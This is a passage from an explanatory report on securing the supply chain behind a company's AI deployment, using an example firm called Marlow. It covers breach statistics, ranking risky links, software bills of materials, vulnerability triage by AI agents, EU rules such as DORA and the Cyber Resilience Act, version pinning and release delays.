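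The provider's 1% also has its own causes, such as the cloud host that intruders used to reach Fireworks the second time. A model with one row per company does not show these causes.

### What the breach statistics count

Several large collections of breaches published in 2026 may offer real percentages to use instead of invented ones. The broadest is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, an American telecoms company. It analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. IBM (2026) published a study of 602 organisations that had suffered a breach, based on research by the Ponemon Institute. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) includes cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business.

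| Source | What it counts | Period | Share involving suppliers or connected software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Confirmed breaches of all kinds | November 2024 to October 2025 | 48% involved a third party |
| Google Cloud (Mandiant cases) | Break-ins to cloud and hosted software | July to December 2025 | 21% abused trust in a third party, 3% came through the software supply chain |
| Wiz | Incidents it highlighted to customers as significant | January to June 2026 | 25% were supply-chain attacks |
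| IBM | Incidents involving AI models or applications | March 2025 to February 2026 | 27% came through connected interfaces, applications or plug-ins |

These percentages measure different things. Verizon's 48%, up from 30% a year earlier, includes flaws in a vendor's product, breaches at a vendor that holds the victim's data, and breaches at a vendor connected to the victim's systems. If Marlow failed to install a security update for software it had bought and someone broke in through the flaw, Verizon would count that as a third-party breach. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches, so such flaws could make up a large part of the 48%. Verizon also found a human element in 62% of breaches, so its categories overlap.

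Some of the increase may come from changes in Verizon's data. Verizon collected more records in bulk this time from large extortion and espionage campaigns, and several of the year's best-known campaigns went through vendors. The share also varies by industry, from 32% in healthcare to 61% in manufacturing, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

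In Google Cloud's report, the share of break-ins that came through software varies widely between samples. Attackers exploited a software flaw in 2% of Mandiant's cases. Over the same six months, they got in through third-party software in 44.5% of a separate set of break-ins to customers' systems on Google Cloud. Many of Mandiant's clients had lost data to thieves who used stolen logins or deceived a help desk. The Google Cloud set includes opportunists who scan for unpatched machines and use them to mine cryptocurrency.

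Wiz counts events it considered important enough to bring to its customers' attention. The supply-chain share rose from about 10% in the second half of 2025 to 25%, while the total number of significant incidents rose by 60%, which implies about four times as many supply-chain attacks. But one attack can affect hundreds of companies or almost none. Wiz says the axios compromise was more than twice as big as any single operation by TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM. Supply-chain attacks could therefore account for much more or much less than a quarter of the damage.

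### IBM's figures on AI systems

IBM's study is the only one of the four with a breakdown of AI incidents. About one in five of the organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. The most common causes were connected software and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. In *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), IBM also reports similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors. The rates would probably differ more if the provider's policy determined most of the risk. This comparison is the most direct evidence against the strong claim, but it is crude because companies that run their own models may differ from the rest in other ways.

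The study probably provides little evidence about break-ins at providers. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) discusses seven types of AI incident from the study, including prompt injection, poisoned data and misconfigured cloud services. None is a break-in at the company that runs the model. A customer whose prompts were stolen from its provider would have had to choose a category that didn't fit, or might never have heard about the theft.

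Emerging Europe also explains the limits of the method. Ponemon did not draw a random sample, so margins of error don't apply, and the researchers think their selection favoured organisations with mature security programmes. Participants reported their own failures, and nobody tested whether those who declined to take part differed from those who did. The costs are estimates rather than figures from company accounts. IBM sells the kinds of identity and encryption products that performed well in the study.

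The cost figures don't show how much worse a provider breach would be. Supply-chain breaches cost about $227,000 more than the average of $4.99 million, a difference of less than 5%. But the study's estimate for a stolen customer record is $192, according to Emerging Europe, and at that rate the average breach would involve about 26,000 records. A breach in which a provider lost millions of conversations would be far larger, so the averages are a poor guide to the event that gets 100 units in the model.

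### The incidents that nobody counts

Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns readers not to treat a share of breaches as a probability. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, someone notices it, the case meets Verizon's criteria, and a contributor knows about it. A company can't conclude from the 48% figure that it has a 48% chance of a third-party breach, because the data leave out organisations that had no breach.

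The shares are misleading because failures are easier to notice at some links than at others. Anyone can download a public package and examine it, and security firms do so within minutes of a release. A break-in at a provider happens on machines that outsiders can't inspect. Suppose packages and providers each had ten incidents in a year, and the public learned of nine at packages and three at providers. Packages would account for 75% of the known incidents but only half of the actual total.

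Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026) describes an experiment in which HD Moore's team at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained decoys, such as passwords and cloud keys, that existed nowhere else, so anyone who tried to use one must have seen the prompt. The team found intruders at at least three companies that run models. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew they had been breached until Dragos told them.

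Intermediaries read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have received them, even when the requests were marked for zero data retention. OpenRouter, a gateway service, then dropped the three companies involved and made 125 endpoints ineligible for zero data retention, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

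Without the decoys, no table of incidents would have included these break-ins. The provider link is therefore riskier than the disclosed cases suggest, though three companies are too few to estimate a rate for providers in general. The experiment also suggests that relying on the provider's policy alone is risky.

Security companies' customer data has similar gaps. Wiz sees the cloud systems of companies that bought its product, and Mandiant sees companies that asked for help. Neither sample is representative of AI deployments, and neither normally includes data from inside the model provider. To estimate each link's share of the risk, researchers would need to follow a representative group of deployments, find the hidden breaches as well as the public ones, and record the loss from each, but nobody has published such a study.

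### Why some would put the provider first

Because the shares of risk are unknown, the dispute over what to secure first depends largely on arguments about how breaches happen. One argument for starting with the provider is that improving its defences protects thousands of customers at once, while a failure there can expose all of them. The provider can also afford specialists that a customer such as a furniture retailer can't.

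The provider also controls the defaults, which matter because many customers never switch on protections that they have to find for themselves. In one set of data that Verizon analysed, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on rented cloud infrastructure without a second login factor. In another, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in vendors' cloud systems. A provider that makes the safe setting automatic protects customers who would never have turned it on themselves. Only the provider can decide not to keep prompts on its own servers, a choice that limits the loss even if all its other defences fail.

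Few security specialists would say that the provider's policy is enough to secure an AI deployment. Among those who publish data, Google Cloud comes closest to saying so. It reports that weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of break-ins on its platform in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second, and suggests that its secure defaults may have pushed attackers towards flaws in customers' software. Google sells cloud services and AI models, so it benefits if customers believe this explanation.

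The percentages are weak evidence that Google's defaults reduced credential break-ins. Third-party software rose from 2.9% to 44.5% of break-ins over the same period, so the share from all other causes combined fell by 43%. The share from credentials fell by 42%, almost the same amount. The figures would look almost identical if the number of credential break-ins had stayed the same while software attacks multiplied. Google's defaults may well have helped, but confirming that would require the actual number of break-ins.

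Even at its strongest, this argument mostly supports choosing a provider with good engineering. Automatic login protection is a technical control, and a customer wouldn't learn about it by comparing retention periods.

### Why others would start with the whole chain

The first argument for the chain view is that packages, hosts and some employees can reach customer records that Marlow never sends to the provider. The public evidence is incomplete, but it also includes many serious thefts at these links, such as those from Mercor through LiteLLM and from Vercel through an employee's connected application.

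Marlow can also do more about these links. It can't improve OpenAI's defences, though it can switch providers, but it can start delaying package updates this week. Even if the provider accounted for half of Marlow's expected loss, an hour spent on Marlow's own pipeline might reduce the total more than an hour spent comparing privacy terms.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) treats data, infrastructure, models and applications as parts of one supply chain. The coalition's members include large AI providers, which have an interest in customers accepting part of the responsibility. Wiz, which sells a product for monitoring the stages of an AI system, argues that each stage depends on the integrity of the one before, so a weakness can spread through the whole system.

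Two think tanks that don't sell security software have published similar conclusions, although they write mainly for governments. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, written for the Atlantic Council, Sherman warns policymakers against concentrating on one component, such as training data, and then moving on to the next fashionable one. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, asks users as well as policymakers to make AI supply chains a priority. It cites a 2025 worm on npm that spread from a handful of widely used packages.

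The chain view's weakness is that it gives little guidance on priorities. A company told that everything matters may spread a small budget over hundreds of packages and dozens of vendors, most of which will never cause it harm.

### Restricting access wherever the breach occurs

Another group would worry less about which link fails than about what an intruder can reach from it. Kiteworks' *Supply Chain Breaches* takes the strongest position, arguing that the only defence that works is "data-layer governance independent of the supply chain". In practice this means a checkpoint in front of the data, of the kind Kiteworks sells, that approves or refuses each request, encrypts the data and keeps a record.

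Verizon supports a milder version of this claim, saying that many of the cloud incidents at vendors that made the news in 2025 resulted from insecure logins or accounts with more permissions than they needed. Wiz found tool servers that required no login in hundreds of environments, and more than a third of these servers returned real data to anonymous callers. One gave out a named person's retirement balance. In cases like these, a basic access check would have blocked the request, whichever company ran the model.

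IBM reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole study, 60% did not report access controls on their AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, about 51% of organisations without an AI-related breach lacked these controls. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but people who have just had a breach may be more willing to call their controls inadequate.

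The word "only" makes Kiteworks's claim too strong. A malicious package inside Marlow's application makes requests with the application's own permissions, so the checkpoint will approve requests for anything the application may normally read. The checkpoint is also another system with access to the data, and Marlow would have to trust its maker. The narrower the permissions, the more the arrangement helps. If the assistant can read only the record of the customer whose email it is answering, the package can copy the records that pass through while it is active, but it can't request the whole database.

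In the loss model, narrowing access differs from the other approaches because Marlow doesn't need to know each link's share of the risk before it starts. If Marlow halved the amount that an intruder could take at every link, including the provider, and the cost fell in proportion, its expected loss would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. The expected loss would still halve if the provider's true chance of failure were 10% instead of 1%. But Marlow can't remove access that the work requires. An assistant that answers refund emails, for example, has to see the customer's order.

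## How an enterprise can assess its chain

Marlow can limit only the access it knows about. Vercel, for example, could not limit what Context.ai could do with an employee's account until somebody noticed the connection. In an assessment, Marlow finds such connections, decides which ones matter most, and checks what their owners say about them.

### The procedure

1. List every use of AI. Purchase records leave out free tools, so the list should also draw on expense claims, the applications connected to employees' accounts, and a question to each team. A tool that someone tried once and forgot may still have a working token.
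2. Trace the data and the credentials. Take one real request and write down every place its text passes through or stays in, for how long, and who can open it. Then take each credential and write down everything it opens. LiteLLM's October attacker got in through an experiment with AI agents, which a team following only its customers' data would probably have missed.
3. List the components and subprocessors behind each use, including packages, model files, agent skills and the vendors' own vendors.
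4. Rank them by what their failure would expose.
5. Ask for evidence, starting at the top of the ranking.
6. Repeat when something changes, such as a model, a vendor, a contract term or an approval rule, and once a year in any case, because some changes go unnoticed.

The ranking leaves out how likely each link is to fail, because nobody has reliable figures for that. Marlow can work out what a link exposes from its own permissions.

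| Rank | Link | What its failure would expose | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build pipeline | Everything the application can reach, plus the pipeline's own credentials | A list of those credentials and of who can change the release rules |
| 2 | Packages in the application | Everything the application can reach | A component list for the version now running |
| 3 | Cloud host | The customer database, backups and stored keys | An audit report, and Marlow's own list of accounts and permissions |
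| 4 | Administrators and contractors | Whatever their accounts open, often the whole database | Each account's login method and the date of its last use |
| 5 | AI gateway | Every new prompt and the keys for all providers | The installed version, and a test that it refuses visitors without a login |
| 6 | Developers' laptops and coding agents | Source code and the developers' keys | A list of installed tools and skills, and of the keys on each laptop |
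| 7 | Prompt logs and vector database | Years of customer conversations | The deletion rule and the date of the oldest record |
| 8 | Model provider | Prompts in progress and any stored files | The retention setting for each project, and a list of the stored files |
| 9 | Applications connected to staff accounts | Those employees' email and documents | The list on the administrator's page, with permissions |
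| 10 | Monitoring vendor | Error records, some with whole prompts | A sample of what Marlow sends, and the vendor's subprocessors |

The provider comes eighth because Marlow sends it one customer's details at a time and deletes its batch files promptly. If Marlow left a year of batch files there, the provider would rank next to the prompt logs. A firm whose staff only use a finished chat product should probably put the provider first, because the provider holds everything they type and the firm has no pipeline or gateway of its own.

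Marlow can check most of this evidence without waiting for a vendor to reply. Reviewing the list of files stored at the provider is a good place to start, because it takes a few minutes and would show whether Marlow has the problem Notion apparently had at Fireworks.

### What a software bill of materials contains

The component list in the second row is usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies, calls for each entry to give the component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and to show which other component it belongs to. The list should include transitive dependencies, and the software's maker should issue a new one with every release. If a detail is missing, the maker should state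 whether it is unknown or withheld. The document creates no new legal requirements, but Marlow can copy its terms into a contract.

The two common SBOM formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and CISA recommends accepting any widely used format. CycloneDX added fields for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added fields for AI systems and datasets in 2024. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what an SBOM for AI should contain. For a model, the guidelines list the producer, the version, a hash of the model file and the earlier models it came from. For the whole system, they list how data flows between components and to outside services, and how the system uses that data. *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that these elements supplement an ordinary SBOM and don't replace it.

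The data-flow element is the most useful addition for Marlow. An ordinary SBOM might list the library that calls OpenAI's models, but it wouldn't show that customers' addresses go to OpenAI. The guidelines also suggest linking to documentation on whether the outside service logs the data. A company that downloads a model can use a hash to check that nobody has swapped the file, but Marlow never receives OpenAI's model file, so it would have to trust OpenAI's entry. OpenAI could also decline to provide an entry, since the G7 elements are voluntary.

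Hosted services in general are difficult to cover with an SBOM. CISA acknowledges that these services change so often that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer. Marlow can reasonably demand an SBOM for a gateway that it installs itself, but a list of the packages on a provider's servers might be out of date within hours.

### How accurate the lists are

CISA wants a company to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect it if the faulty part isn't on its component list. Current tools don't justify that much confidence.

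*Mind the Gap* (2026) ran three widely used tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on the same JavaScript and Rust projects. The tools' dependency lists differed substantially, especially for projects with no lock file, and some lists were empty. None of the tools ever filled in the supplier field, so Marlow could not have used their lists to find out who supplied a package.

Python results are similar. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) checked tools' lists against projects whose contents the researchers had established. The tools were moderately accurate at finding packages and generally poor at describing them. GitHub's tool, for example, got the version right 66.6% of the time, which is a serious weakness when a company needs to know whether it has version 1.82.7 or 1.82.6.

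Tools also miss software installed by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 public container images, 51% of which included at least one such package. Well-known tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the list a tool produces by using files that confuse the tool, according to research described in *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review.

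These studies are a reason to improve the lists rather than do without them. Marlow can keep a lock file, make one list from the source code and another from the finished container image, and investigate the differences. It can also install an obscure package by hand in a test image and check whether its tool finds it. The tool is itself a dependency that can be compromised, as happened to LiteLLM through Trivy in March, so Marlow should run it without access to publishing credentials.

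### Whether a known flaw matters

Once Marlow has a list, a scanner can compare it with databases of known vulnerabilities, and will probably report far more vulnerabilities than Marlow can fix. Many don't matter, because the application never uses the faulty part of the package. A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records whether a particular flaw affects a particular product. The producer may declare, for example, that its product includes the package but never runs the faulty function. This saves customers a lot of work if they trust the producer's analysis, but the producer has a commercial reason to declare its product unaffected.

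When no statement exists, someone has to work out whether a vulnerability affects the project. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. It used 75 cases from 35 real Go, Java and Python projects, each case involving a known vulnerability in a dependency. Security experts spent about half an hour on each case and concluded that the vulnerability affected the project in only 22 of them. In 38 of the others, the project never ran the faulty code.

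Ordinary scanners did badly. Only 26% of Trivy's alarms were right, and it missed 41% of the real cases. For Google's OSV-Scanner, the figures were 27% and 23%. The agents did much better. The table applies the results of three of the nine models to 100 suspected flaws, assuming that 29 are real, the same share as in the benchmark.

| Model | Real flaws found | Real flaws missed | False alarms | Approximate cost |
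|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 3 | 8 | $60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 8 | 3 | $108 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 9 | 7 | $8 |

An expert would need about 50 hours for the same work. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate overall, at 89.3% against 88.4% for Opus 4.6, but it missed more than twice as many real flaws as Opus 4.6 did. Marlow should prefer Opus 4.6 here, because a false alarm wastes half an hour, while a missed flaw could lead to the loss of the customer database. Since the test, providers have released stronger models, which should do better.

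The agents were worse at explaining why a project was safe. GPT-5.5 did best, choosing the right category in 78.2% of cases. The explanation matters because it shows what changes could make the project unsafe. For example, if a project is safe only because a feature is switched off, someone can make it unsafe by changing a setting.

The benchmark is small and includes no npm packages. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agents' explanations marked wrong were defensible, because a project can be safe for two reasons and the benchmark accepts only one. Even the experts' reviewers changed about 12% of their first labels. For now, it makes sense to let an agent decide which flaws a person looks at first, but not to let it close cases on the most exposed systems without human review.

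### Build levels, project scores and questionnaires

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of levels for how securely a project builds its software. At Build Level 1, the project publishes a record of how it built a package. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record, which makes it harder to forge. At Level 3, the service also keeps builds separate from each other and stores the signing key where the build steps can't access it.

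An SLSA build level is more useful than a vendor's assurance that its pipeline is secure, because it names specific properties that a customer can ask about. But Level 3 protects the key that signs the record, not every credential in the pipeline, so a project could reach Level 3 and still expose its publishing password to a scanner. The build levels also don't cover who may change the source code or the release rules, so a high level would not have stopped LiteLLM's October attacker. A newer part of SLSA has separate levels for control of the source code.

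OpenSSF Scorecard is a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation that examines a public project's repository. It scores practices such as code review, pinning dependencies and limiting token permissions from 0 to 10. One check looks for workflows that run outsiders' code with the project's privileges, the weakness attackers used to take over Trivy. Because Scorecard examines the repository, a forgotten master key in another system would not affect the score.

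A package's total Scorecard score is a poor guide to how many flaws it has. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), Zahan and colleagues compared Scorecard results with reported vulnerabilities for npm and PyPI packages. Their models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities, and packages with higher totals had more of them, perhaps because people examine well-run projects more closely. Marlow would learn more from the individual checks, especially those on tokens and workflows, for the few packages that could harm it most.

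Vendor questionnaires cover things that an outsider can't scan, such as staff access and incident plans. But vendors fill them in themselves, and standard versions can run to hundreds of questions, which encourages vendors to answer quickly from similar forms they have on file. Even a true answer can mislead. Fireworks could truthfully have answered that its inference service keeps nothing by default, which would have misled a customer who had batch files stored there. It is better to ask "Which of our files do you have today?" than "Do you retain customer data?" because the customer can check a list of files. An audit report such as SOC 2 adds tests by an outside auditor.

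Questionnaires still have some value as a record. If the contract makes the answers binding, a false one gives Marlow a claim later.

### What an inventory does in an incident

When news broke in October that LiteLLM 1.107.0 was malicious, a company that stored an SBOM for every build could search its SBOMs for that version and find within minutes which applications included it. The company's list of credentials would then show which keys to replace. Without these records, engineers would have to inspect machines one by one while the attacker tried the stolen keys. CISA expects companies with SBOMs to respond much faster than those without.

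The search covers only components that somebody has listed. An SBOM for Marlow's application would include LiteLLM but normally not Trivy, which is a pipeline tool rather than part of the application. It would also leave out developers' computers, such as the one where Callum McMahon noticed the March release. The pipeline and these computers therefore need their own lists.

An inventory cannot predict which release will be malicious. Even a perfect SBOM would have recorded version 1.107.0 as an ordinary update when it appeared. An inventory helps a company respond faster after the first warning, but it does not shorten the time between the upload and that warning.

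### DORA's register and subcontracting rules

European law already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to do much of this assessment. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) provides the templates. In these templates, a direct supplier has rank 1, and subcontractors further down the chain have higher numbers. If a bank used Notion, for example, Notion would have rank 1, Fireworks rank 2 and Fireworks's cloud host rank 3.

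The register must include all direct suppliers, but subcontractors only if they "effectively underpin" a service that supports a critical or important function. These include subcontractors whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service. Fireworks might not have qualified in this example, since Notion could presumably have kept running without classifying old chats. The register is also based on contracts, so it leaves out the developers of free packages. Other DORA rules require firms to track third-party libraries, in some cases only "to the extent possible", according to the text on Springlex (2024).

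The EBA, the EU's banking authority, explains that firms submit the register every year and whenever their supervisor asks for it. The EU's supervisory authorities used these registers to decide which technology companies are critical to European finance, and published the first list in November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

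The EU's subcontracting rules for financial firms are stricter than most terms a small customer could negotiate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) requires a financial firm to decide before signing whether the supplier may subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function. The firm may agree only if the supplier can identify all the subcontractors and each one grants the firm and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does. The contract must require notice of important changes to the subcontracting, and the supplier may make them only if the firm approves or doesn't object in time. If the supplier goes ahead despite an objection, the firm can have the right to end the contract. The firm may use the supplier's own risk assessment but remains responsible for the result.

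The audit rights in OpenAI's standard addendum are much narrower than these, so a bank using OpenAI for a critical function would need additional terms. Marlow isn't a financial firm and DORA doesn't apply to it, but it could copy the idea of ranks at no cost. Listing each supplier's own suppliers in its table would have helped a Notion customer ask about Fireworks before November.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

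The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software as well as devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects their product's security. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also applies to open-source stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

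According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within one month. Manufacturers submit the reports through a single platform to the national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

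The Act is useful to a customer such as Marlow because the manufacturer must also inform affected users. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) explains that the early warning must name the product version, so a manufacturer needs to have that detail ready on the first day. The same guide warns manufacturers not to rely on the platform's countdown, which can show a notification as overdue before the legal deadline.

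Marlow won't learn of every failure in its chain through the Act. A volunteer who maintains a free package is not normally a manufacturer under the Act, and a hosted service that isn't part of a product is generally outside its scope. Marlow has no reporting duty for an assistant it built for its own staff, but it might have one if it sold a lamp controlled by its own app.

Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery. Manufacturers will then need an SBOM in their technical documentation. *Mind the Gap* warns that they will rely on the same inconsistent tools and may break the rules without any way of noticing.

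### Recent changes and voluntary guidance

In July 2026 the Commission published a draft amendment that would push back the deadlines for the Cyber Resilience Act's technical standards by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). This would affect when manufacturers get detailed instructions but would not delay their duties. A change to the AI Act that aligns its cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act became applicable on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. The requirement applies to high-risk AI systems, and a furniture retailer's support assistant is unlikely to be one.

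Another proposal would let companies file a single incident report to comply with several laws, including DORA and the GDPR. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes it as "report once, share many". Until the proposal takes effect, a company covered by more than one of these laws must follow each law's reporting procedure and meet its deadline.

The American documents are mostly voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, stresses traceability and documentation of a system's data, inputs and design, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). NIST's 2024 guide to secure development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends checking the origin and integrity of a model or dataset before using it. Few developers seem to do this, judging by the code that Nguyen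 and colleagues examined.

### Five questions for a small firm

A firm with ten employees won't compare SBOM tools or read a delegated regulation. If it can ask only five questions, these would cover most of the failures that have hurt other companies:

1. Which AI tools do we use, including free ones, and which of our accounts can each of them open?
2. Where do copies of our prompts, answers and uploaded files remain, and when does each copy disappear?
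3. Which keys and passwords could someone steal from our software or our host, and can we replace all of them today?
4. If a package or tool turned out to be malicious this morning, how would we find out whether we had installed it?
5. Which suppliers would have to tell us about a breach, how quickly, and who here would read the message?

The firm can answer the first three questions mostly from its own settings and accounts. If an outside developer built the software, the firm needs to ask that developer the fourth question. "We would check the lock file and the stored component lists" is a much better answer than "we always use the latest version". To answer the fifth, the firm has to look in its contracts and check that the contact address doesn't belong to someone who has left.

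## How an enterprise can limit the harm

Once Marlow has ranked its links, it can try to keep harmful components out of its software, and it can limit what they can steal if they get in. Keeping them out helps mainly against malicious packages, model files and skills, while limiting what can be stolen also helps when a host or a provider fails.

### Fewer packages and fixed versions

A malicious release can't hurt a company that doesn't use the package. When attackers published a harmful version of Mistral's client library in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected because its gateway sends requests straight to Mistral's servers without loading the library. A company that avoids a package this way has to write and maintain more code itself, so the approach makes most sense for small jobs.

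Marlow can pin the packages it keeps, fixing each dependency to one exact version, ideally with a hash that identifies the file. The installer then ignores newer versions and, if there is a hash, rejects a changed file. But if a developer updates the pinned versions while a malicious release is on the registry, the new hash will match the malicious file.

Pinning also has to cover transitive dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated what happens when projects pin only their direct dependencies, the packages they chose themselves. The study reconstructed the dependencies of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects at five dates over a year, then did the same with every direct dependency pinned. In both cases, it counted the places where a new release would enter a project automatically.

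On average, pinning barely changed the count, from 432 open links to 428. The effect depended on the size of the project. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of open links by roughly:

e^(−0.519 + 0.084 ln n)

Here n is the total number of packages in the project. With 50 packages the result is about 0.83, so pinning closes 17% of the links. The benefit disappears at 498 packages, and with 2,000 packages pinning leaves about 13% more links open than before. About a quarter of the GitHub projects had more than 498 packages.

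The benefit is small because the median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and pinning the 11 doesn't fix the versions of the 150. The increase seen in large projects comes from how npm resolves version conflicts. npm shares one copy of a package where possible, but if Marlow pins version 7.5 and another package requires 7.6, it installs both, and each may bring in further packages. Most other installers allow only one version, so pinning there causes more conflicts but shouldn't add links to the dependency chain.

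Pinned projects also missed fixes. They had an average of 2.7 dependencies with known vulnerabilities, compared with 2.1 without pinning. The simulation assumed that nobody updated a pinned package by hand all year, so a team that makes those updates would do better.

The claim in the paper's title is too strong for a company like Marlow. The finding matters more to people who publish packages, because npm doesn't pass a package's lock file on to its users. For applications, He et al. recommend a lock file, which also pins the versions of transitive dependencies. Only 44% of the GitHub projects in the study had one.

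A lock file doesn't cover everything a company downloads. Container images and build tools also need fixed hashes, because their labels can later point to different contents. Skills have the same weakness. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill's script named a package without fixing its version. The package was harmless or didn't exist when a reviewer looked at the skill, and the attacker could publish a harmful version later without changing the skill. Pinning the package would have prevented this with almost no effort.

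### Release delays

Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) uses LiteLLM to show how a release delay works. If a malicious version came out yesterday and a safe one three weeks ago, an installer with a one-week delay picks the safe one. Most installers now have this feature. According to Willison, npm added it in February 2026, and since April pip, Python's standard installer, has accepted delays of a set number of days.

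William Woodruff argued for delays in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) summarised. EarlyTerms' *Dependency Cooldowns* reports that eight of ten recent attacks Woodruff examined had a window of less than a week, so a one-week delay would have stopped those eight and missed the other two. Ten attacks is a very small sample, and even if it were random, the true share of attacks that a one-week delay would stop could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

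The attacks on LiteLLM, Telnyx and axios in 2026 support Woodruff's argument. Their malicious releases stayed on the registries for between 1 hour 43 minutes and 3 hours 42 minutes, so a one-day delay would have been enough to avoid them. But these are famous cases that people noticed quickly. He et al. cite a 2020 study in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to report and remove. Detection seems to have become much faster since then, at least for popular packages, but a week's delay gives little protection against an attack that nobody notices for months.

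No published study seems to have measured whether projects that delay updates suffer fewer compromises. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing updates. In the ten months after GitHub added a delay setting to Dependabot, 135 of the projects (9%) adopted a delay, usually of seven days. Another project misnamed the setting, so its configuration file appeared to impose a four-day delay but imposed none. A company should test its delay by requesting a version that came out that morning.

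The delay seems to cause little trouble. Semgrep had to exempt its own internal packages, because nobody wanted to wait a week for them, and a registry that didn't record upload times. One service went down for a few minutes during the project, but a change of installer made at the same time caused the outage. Semgrep sells security software, but the delay is a free setting that others can use without buying anything from the company.

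A delay works only if somebody withdraws the bad version before the delay ends. Registries remove malware, but they usually leave versions with ordinary bugs available. In July 2026, two LiteLLM versions broke a cost-saving feature for some customers, whose daily spending doubled or tripled. LiteLLM published a fix on 10 July. If the faulty versions stayed on the registry, a customer with a one-week delay could have installed one on 11 July and then waited until 17 July for the fix.

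ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns* repeats Datadog's warning that a patient attacker may write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period ends. A scanner that reads the code could still find the malware during that time, but there would be no crash or strange connection for anyone to notice.

### Two releases on 21 October

The main objection to delays is that they postpone urgent fixes. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers noticed bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them at the time. This year the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, turned them into working attacks.

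InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release. A company that delayed every update by a week would have left its servers vulnerable until 28 October.

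The malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 came out on the same day as the PHP fixes. A company that installed every available update on 21 October would have fixed PHP but might also have installed credential-stealing malware. Delaying every update would have avoided the malware but left PHP open to attack.

Heffner, in *patch fast let it bake*, resolves the conflict by treating fixes for known flaws differently from other new releases. Marlow could turn that idea into a rule:

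1. Every new version waits seven days by default.
2. Marlow makes an exception when a published advisory reports a serious flaw in a version it runs and attackers could reach that flaw.
3. Someone confirms the advisory through a separate channel, such as a national security agency, because an attacker could present a malicious release as an urgent fix.
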